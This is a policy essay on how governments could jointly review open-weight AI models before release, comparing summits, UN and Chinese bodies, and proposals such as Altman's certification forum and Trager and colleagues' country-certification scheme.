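China is not a member of the network. In 2025 several Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to foreign institutes. Its members and the network could run the same tests on a published model such as GLM-5.3. Both sides would learn whether their methods give the same results without having to reveal an unreleased model.

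### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The United States and China both attended the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and signed its declaration on the risks of frontier AI. A smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, also agreed there that governments should help test new models before and after release.

In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable, to assess their models against it, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. The signatories included Meta, Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), but not Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

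Each company sets its own thresholds under the Seoul commitments, so companies can make very different decisions and still comply. Z.ai acted in the spirit of the commitments when it delayed GLM-5.3 to strengthen its controls, but it then published a model that refused none of Irregular's simulated attacks. An outsider can't say that this broke the commitments without knowing what risk Z.ai considers intolerable.

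Later summits moved away from testing. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the final statement, but the United States and the UK declined to. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 drew delegates from over 100 countries and focused on practical uses of AI in fields such as health care and farming, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. The summits have become much broader since Bletchley, but the Seoul commitments are still their most specific result on whether to release a model.

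### The UN and China's proposed organisation

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts summarise the evidence without recommending policies. All member states can take part in the Dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will next meet in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

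The General Assembly can outvote the United States, which the G20 can't do. It approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States against. But Assembly resolutions don't bind governments in matters like this, and a treaty binds only the states that join it. A majority could recommend that developers have their open weights reviewed, but it couldn't make American or Chinese companies comply.

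The panel could be more useful for open weights than the Dialogue. Governments disagree about how far open models trail closed ones and how much risk a release adds. A joint account of the evidence by experts from many countries would be harder to dismiss as American or Chinese propaganda. But an annual report would be too slow for assessing a single model.

China proposed its World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, probably to be based in Shanghai. It is meant to help developing countries use AI and to bring national rules and technical standards closer together. At the Shanghai conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

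Such an organisation would include China, which is home to most leading open-weight developers and is not in the G7. Chinese companies might accept a test for dangerous skills more readily from this organisation than from Britain. But most of its members would be countries that want free, capable models soon, and they may not want China to hold those models back. The United States is also unlikely to accept a standard from a body that China leads.

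### What governments say they want

Trump says AI is "almost completely good" but has some bad elements that need careful management. In Shenzhen he told APEC leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah. IAPS reports that in New Delhi his officials rejected global governance and presented American technology as the way for other countries to control their own AI. This position leaves room for talks with China and voluntary testing, but little for an international body that could delay the release of an American model.

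China says it wants broad participation and firm human control. Xi has called for more laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries (quoted in Tech Policy Press's *From Competition to Cooperation*). The coalition that Amodei and Hassabis proposed at Évian is the sort of group the initiative opposes. But China doesn't object to every control on weights, since it plans to license the export of large models itself.

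The EU presents its AI Act as a way to support innovation while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act already places binding duties on developers of the most powerful open models, so the EU has less need for a new forum to create them. But it still wants other countries to coordinate with it. If an international standard were weaker than the Act, companies would still have to comply with the Act in Europe.

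Countries without leading developers have the least power to write AI rules, though they have the most to fear from a lack of them. Carney told APEC that the absence of global governance was an "enormous risk" and that it was "past time" to develop international frameworks. Several middle powers have already acted on their own. GCSP notes that Brazil and South Korea have passed AI laws and that the United Arab Emirates has published a framework for frontier risks. India used its summit to emphasise inclusive growth, a goal that favours cheap access to capable models over delaying their release.

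### A quick agreement or a wide one

A small group usually agrees faster because fewer governments can block the text. If each member had an independent 95 percent chance of accepting it, all seven G7 governments would agree about 70 percent of the time (0.95^7), and all 21 G20 members about 34 percent. But a small group may leave out the countries that matter. If developers published ten open models in a year that were each the first with some dangerous skill, seven in China, two in the United States and one in France, a G7 agreement would cover only three of them.

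| Who agrees to a 30-day hold | Governments that must accept | Releases delayed |
|---|---|---|
| The EU, the UK, Canada, Japan and South Korea | 5 | 1 of 10 |
| The G7 | 7 | 3 of 10 |
| The United States and China | 2 | 9 of 10 |
| The G20 | 21 | 10 of 10 |

An agreement between the United States and China looks best in this table, but these are also the two hardest governments to persuade. If each independently had a 50 percent chance of accepting the hold, the chance that both would accept it would be 25 percent. If the other 19 G20 members each had a 95 percent chance, the chance that all 21 would accept would be about 9 percent. But governments influence one another, and most of the others would probably find it easier to accept a rule that Washington and Beijing had already agreed. Singer (2026), who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, similarly argues that the two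 countries have to build the foundation for everyone else.

A deal between two countries would leave a gap that grows over time. A developer could release its model through a subsidiary in a third country, or a company there could build a comparable model. The G20 or the UN would then help bring those countries into the deal, even if neither could have written the rule.

FATF shows that a small group can act quickly but leave out an important country for years. It issued its first recommendations in 1990, less than a year after the G7 created it, but China became a member only in 2007. For money laundering, 17 years of partial coverage was better than nothing, because banks in member countries could refuse suspicious transfers from elsewhere. A hospital in a member country has no similar way to block harm from a model published in China. A small group therefore gains little by agreeing on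 a hold without China, but it can usefully agree on tests. The institutes' network could publish a method for worst-case fine-tuning next year, and a Chinese reviewer could use it without joining the network.

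## What an international review agreement would have to contain

An international review agreement would have to define which models it covers, set common tests and a pass mark, and specify who runs the tests and which other countries accept the results. It would also have to protect secrets, require governments to warn one another, and attach a consequence to releases that skip review. Without terms agreed before a developer submits a model, a Chinese reviewer who borrowed a foreign method for worst-case fine-tuning would still have to decide which models to test, what result is too dangerous, and whether to warn anyone abroad. Governments, companies and researchers have worked on each of these parts, but no agreement among states combines them.

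### Which models, and what counts as passing

National rules already identify powerful models by training compute, size or skill, but their thresholds differ, and the American one is classified. Countries can't apply a common rule if one of them may not tell the others its threshold, so the agreement would need its own public threshold. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives 10^24 training operations as an example, which regulators would adjust as training becomes more efficient. That threshold would have covered Kimi K2, which is well below the EU's. Countries with many small developers would probably want a higher number.

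Governments will also want to exempt military models. The EU's AI Act excludes systems sold exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and similar exemptions recur in the laws covered by *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). A government could abuse such an exemption by calling a capable model military. A simple limit would be to end the exemption as soon as a developer plans to publish the model's weights, because a model that anyone can download is not exclusively military.

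Work on common tests is further along than work on a common pass mark. The testing institutes have run joint exercises, the UK has promised draft technical standards, and OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, calls for common measurements. But when OpenAI later proposed shared safety thresholds for developers, it left open where to set them and how a developer would pass, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary. Governments would disagree on both points for good reasons. For example, a country whose hospitals run old software has more to fear from a model that writes exploits than a country whose start-ups depend on free models.

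A pass mark also means little unless all reviewers test equally hard. Suppose a model fails if it completes a simulated attack even once, and it does so in 10 percent of attempts. A reviewer who makes 10 attempts has a 35 percent chance of passing it (0.9^10), while one who makes 50 has a 0.5 percent chance. The agreement would have to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the amount of hostile fine-tuning, or a lenient government could approve a dangerous model by testing it only briefly.

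### Who tests, and whose result counts

Government institutes and private evaluators now share the work of reviewing models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreements OpenAI signed in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, these evaluators can see source code, training data and unfinished models. They can publish what they find, but they don't decide whether a model is released.

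Even close allies disagree about who should test new models first. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in September the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK's AISI tested them, "because they're American companies". By 11 October, the administration had dropped its request that developers withhold unreleased models from AISI, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Since Washington hesitated to let British testers in, it seems unlikely to welcome Chinese ones.

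Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's review instead of repeating it, which would avoid the need for many foreign testers. Without it, if five countries each took 30 days to review a model, one after another, the developer would wait 150 days, longer than some estimates of the lag between closed and open models. China already uses a form of mutual recognition in aviation. It accepts a foreign flight crew's licence if the country that issued it applies standards at least as strict as the minimum set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency.

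If countries accept one another's reviews, developers have a reason to look for the most lenient reviewer. If reviewers in one country miss 5 percent of dangerous models and reviewers in another miss 20 percent, a developer in a hurry will prefer the second country. Two existing practices could help. National bodies that certify electrical equipment review one another's work under an international scheme, which also bars countries from repeating tests. Governments that jointly control exports of weapons technology follow a "no undercut" policy, which keeps a buyer refused by one member from turning to another.

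A government that distrusts a foreign airline's safety certificate can keep the airline's planes out, but if it distrusts a foreign approval of an open-weight model, its citizens can still download the weights. The members would therefore have to agree on whose decision counts for everyone. If the developer's home country decides alone, the most lenient member sets the standard. If every member has a veto, ten members that each independently object to 5 percent of models will together block about 40 percent (1 − 0.95^10). A workable compromise might leave the decision with the home country but give the other members the test results ten days before publication and the right to a reasoned answer if they object.

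### Secrets, warnings and penalties

A developer about to publish its weights has less to hide than the maker of a closed model, but it may still want to protect its training data and methods. Reviewers also have to protect their test questions and any copy of the model they have trained to do harm. Trager and colleagues would let each country's regulator examine its own companies, so that an international body would see much less confidential information. To protect the rest, they point to the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began to use intelligence from member states after inspectors had missed nuclear sites in Iraq. The agency limited access to this intelligence to a few staff, made them sign confidentiality agreements and punished breaches. Trager and colleagues expect such measures to reduce the problem but not solve it, since a government may still refuse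 to share what it knows about the most advanced models.

Governments have only begun to set up ways to warn each other. The United States and China plan a channel for AI incidents, and G7 discussions this year covered sharing information about incidents, according to Brookings. OpenAI has proposed common severity levels and reporting thresholds, along with secure channels between governments and operators of critical infrastructure, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports.

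The main difficulty is that a detailed warning can be dangerous. If reviewers discover that a model can break into a common browser, a full report would give the method to every member's intelligence service. The first notice could instead name the model, the kind of danger and the planned release date, and reviewers could send the exploit only to the browser's maker.

The EU can already fine a developer or order a model off the market, but most countries have no comparable power. National regulators could enforce an international standard, as Brookings notes they do with the Basel III rules on bank capital. For open weights, a penalty has to deter the developer before release or restrict its next model. Governments would disagree about whether to punish the company or the country that failed to control it, and the two most developed proposals also differ on this.

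### Altman's certification body

Sam Altman proposed a US-led international forum in a *Financial Times* article published on 1 July 2026. The forum would set accepted standards, analyse what models can do, and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Government representatives and independent experts would sit on it. Altman also wants it to oversee AI laboratories and protect them from commercial pressure to race ahead unsafely.

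A country would join by committing to the forum's rules. Its companies would undergo regular audits and certification, and in return get dependable access to advanced systems. In his article, as translated in *Al Bayan*, Altman suggests starting with the G7 countries. His precedents are aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported during the Cold War.

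It is unclear whether China could join. In May OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company would support an American-led body with China as a member, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). After the G7 lunch in June he spoke only of democratic countries. OpenAI has also become more cautious about compulsory rules. It said in September that its proposed standards would not automatically create licences or mandatory reviews before release, so governments would have to add those.

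The forum, like the coalition discussed at the G7 lunch, would offer little to a laboratory that trains its own model and gives the weights away. Even countries that depend on closed American models might doubt that their access would last, after the US government cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Other governments would want a promise that binds Washington as well as the companies before they accepted rules in exchange for access, and Altman's article doesn't include one.

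### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, an idea they borrow from aviation and shipping. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well a country supervises its airlines and publishes the results. The US aviation regulator can then bar that country's airlines from flying to the United States, and China and the EU have related policies. In shipping, a country that neglects international standards may find its ships detained in foreign ports or refused entry. In both cases the international body only audits, and individual states impose the penalties.

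For AI, the scheme would work as follows:

1. The organization sets minimum standards with national regulators and outside experts.
2. Each country writes the standards into law and supervises its own companies. A country without enough experts can ask the organization to examine companies on its behalf.
3. The organization checks whether the country has the right laws and actually enforces them.
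4. Certified countries refuse imports of products made with AI from uncertified ones, and may also refuse to sell them advanced chips.

The agreement could also require countries to adopt these trade restrictions before they can be certified. Each government usually hopes that another will take on the burden of punishing a rule-breaker. With this requirement, punishment would be automatic, and governments would have to cooperate to avoid it.

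The precedents are encouraging but not conclusive. The share of countries complying with the recommendations of FATF, the anti-money-laundering body, rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022, but that does not show that money laundering fell. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold, though better aircraft surely contributed.

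The design fits open-weight models badly. Trager and colleagues want national regulators to prevent unauthorised copying of a model's weights and "impermissible forms of fine tuning". No published model can meet that condition, so the organization would need a separate standard for models that regulators allow developers to publish. The import rule is also hard to apply to free models, because a customs officer can't tell which model helped write an accounting program. Companies would have to keep records of the AI they used, and some would falsify them.

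World Trade Organization rules may also limit the trade restrictions. A country can restrict trade to protect life or its essential security, but a WTO panel may examine how much the measure contributes to that aim and whether a less restrictive one would work. Trager and colleagues think restrictions based on agreed standards would probably be allowed if they are effective. Effectiveness is hard to show for open-weight models, because refusing to import software built with an unreviewed model doesn't stop a criminal from downloading that model, although it might discourage other developers from skipping review.

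### Checking compliance before and after publication

Once the weights are public, anyone can repeat the reviewers' tests. If the review certificate includes the approved file's hash, anyone can also confirm that the published model is the one the reviewers saw. A developer that also publishes compressed versions would need a hash for each.

These checks detect a breach only after the release, and their results can be ambiguous. If a foreign institute gets a higher score three months later, the first reviewer may have been careless, or someone may have built better tools since. The institute would have to repeat the test with the original tools to find out which.

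Checking a model before release requires one of two kinds of access, and rival states have reasons to refuse both. One is access to the finished weights. If China sent an unreleased model to American testers and they judged it safe, China would lose little, since the weights were about to become public anyway. If they judged it too dangerous to publish, the US government would have a Chinese model that can break into computer networks. The testers could instead travel to China and work on a guarded server there, but they would have to run their own tests, some of them classified, on a computer that Chinese officials control.

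The other kind is access to the computers used in training. Trager and colleagues suggest licensing data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, requiring them to report large training runs, and keeping a registry of who owns such chips. Other countries could then learn months ahead that a large model is coming, but not what it can do or whether its developer means to publish it. Many smaller runs would also be missed, since by the earlier estimate 750 chips are enough to train a capable distilled model in a week.

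SiliconANGLE contrasts AI with aircraft and nuclear enrichment plants, which inspectors can visit and examine, whereas outsiders see little of what happens inside a data centre. The nuclear comparison is also weak because the IAEA's inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty verify the declarations of countries without nuclear weapons, while an AI inspectorate would mainly have to examine the United States and China, the two countries best able to refuse inspection.

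### A model from country A, recognised in B and copied in C

Suppose countries A and B belong to an agreement and country C does not. A developer in A submits an open-weight model, and the reviewers find that it can build working exploits. The developer weakens that skill, the reviewers test the new version, and A certifies it. B recognises the certificate. The day after the developer publishes the weights, a website in C posts a copy, called a mirror. Two weeks later, somebody in C retrains the model to restore the skill and posts the result on the same site.

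| Duty | In A | In B | In C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit the model before release | The developer did so | A's review is enough | None |
| Host only the approved file | Hosts check the hash | Hosts check the hash | The mirror can host any version |
| Warn others of a danger | The reviewer tells members | Officials warn hospitals and software makers | None |
| Remove a dangerous version | Hosts must comply | Hosts must comply | The mirror can refuse |
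| Face a penalty | Possible | Possible | Only if members restrict trade with C |

The exact copy adds no harm beyond what A had already accepted. The retrained version is dangerous, and it has appeared even though everyone in A and B kept the rules. People in both countries can download it from C, as can anyone who wants to attack them. B could block the website, but people can get around the block. Only the first duty could have prevented this. If the reviewers in A had tried to restore the skill themselves and found it easy, they could have refused to let the developer publish.

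The outcome is worse if the mirror site gets the weights early. Suppose state A allows only vetted laboratories to have the unweakened model, and one of them, in state B, leaks it to a mirror site in state C. State B can prosecute the laboratory, but the model is already public. The agreement would therefore need security rules for everyone who receives weights during a review, including the reviewers.

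The agreement could base the duty to submit a model for review on who controls the developer and where the model was trained, instead of where it is uploaded. This would help stop a developer in country A from avoiding review by publishing through a subsidiary in country C. It wouldn't help if the whole company moved to C, though the company would then have to find chips and engineers there.

### Staying outside, and how few members are enough

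Country C has reasons to stay out. Its businesses can use the free models that members publish, and it gains some safety from the members' reviews without paying for them. It may also attract developers who don't want to wait. Joining could be expensive for a poor country if its software companies had built their products on models that the agreement doesn't recognise.

Whether a developer in C would submit to a review voluntarily depends on where its money comes from. Suppose it has annual sales of $200 million and a review would cost it $10 million in testing and delayed business. If members bar the services of developers that skip review, submitting pays once customers in member states account for more than 5 percent of its sales. For a developer with sales of $20 million and the same review costs, the threshold would be 50 percent. A developer funded by government grants or a billionaire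 might not submit however large that share was.

A few large markets could be enough to influence commercial developers, but an agreement would still have to include China and the United States to cover everyone who might be the first to publish a dangerous model.

Certifying countries rather than companies makes China's absence a particular problem. If China stayed out, Moonshot could not earn access to members' markets even by submitting every model to a British reviewer. The agreement could let companies from non-member countries apply individually, which would give them a reason to cooperate before their governments do. Trager and colleagues consider a related option, in which the organization or a leading state monitors foreign companies directly. They warn that this would be controversial and could make certification less attractive to governments.

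They also recommend starting with a small group if a wide agreement takes too long, but a small group could collapse if a large market such as the United States or the EU left. If members account for 12 percent of the first developer's sales and a country with 8 percent leaves, the remaining 4 percent no longer justifies a review. The developer then stops submitting its models, which gives the remaining members less reason to stay.

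### Whether an agreement would entrench the leaders

Altman wrote that laboratories build the technology but citizens and their elected representatives should make the rules. ECO's *O plano de Sam Altman para “tornar a IA segura para todos”* (2026) nevertheless points to a tension between spreading the benefits of AI and giving the United States the central role in governing it. OpenAI would also profit from the design, because the reward for joining is access to models that it and a few other companies sell. Each new member is a potential market for these companies, which is a good reason not to let them set the pass mark.

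The scheme that Trager and colleagues propose is less favourable to particular companies, though two of its twelve authors worked at Microsoft. It could still entrench the countries that lead in AI, because it suggests a governing board like the IAEA's, which reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. The United States and China might not join without reserved seats. But countries that only use AI would then have less say over which free models their businesses may build on, so Trager and colleagues also want board seats for those countries, technical experts and civil society.

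Voting rules can limit the leaders' power further. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal votes, so companies can't outvote everyone else. An AI body could give developers of open and closed models equal weight on its technical committees. It could also publish the reasons for each refusal, so that a start-up would know what to change before resubmitting the model.
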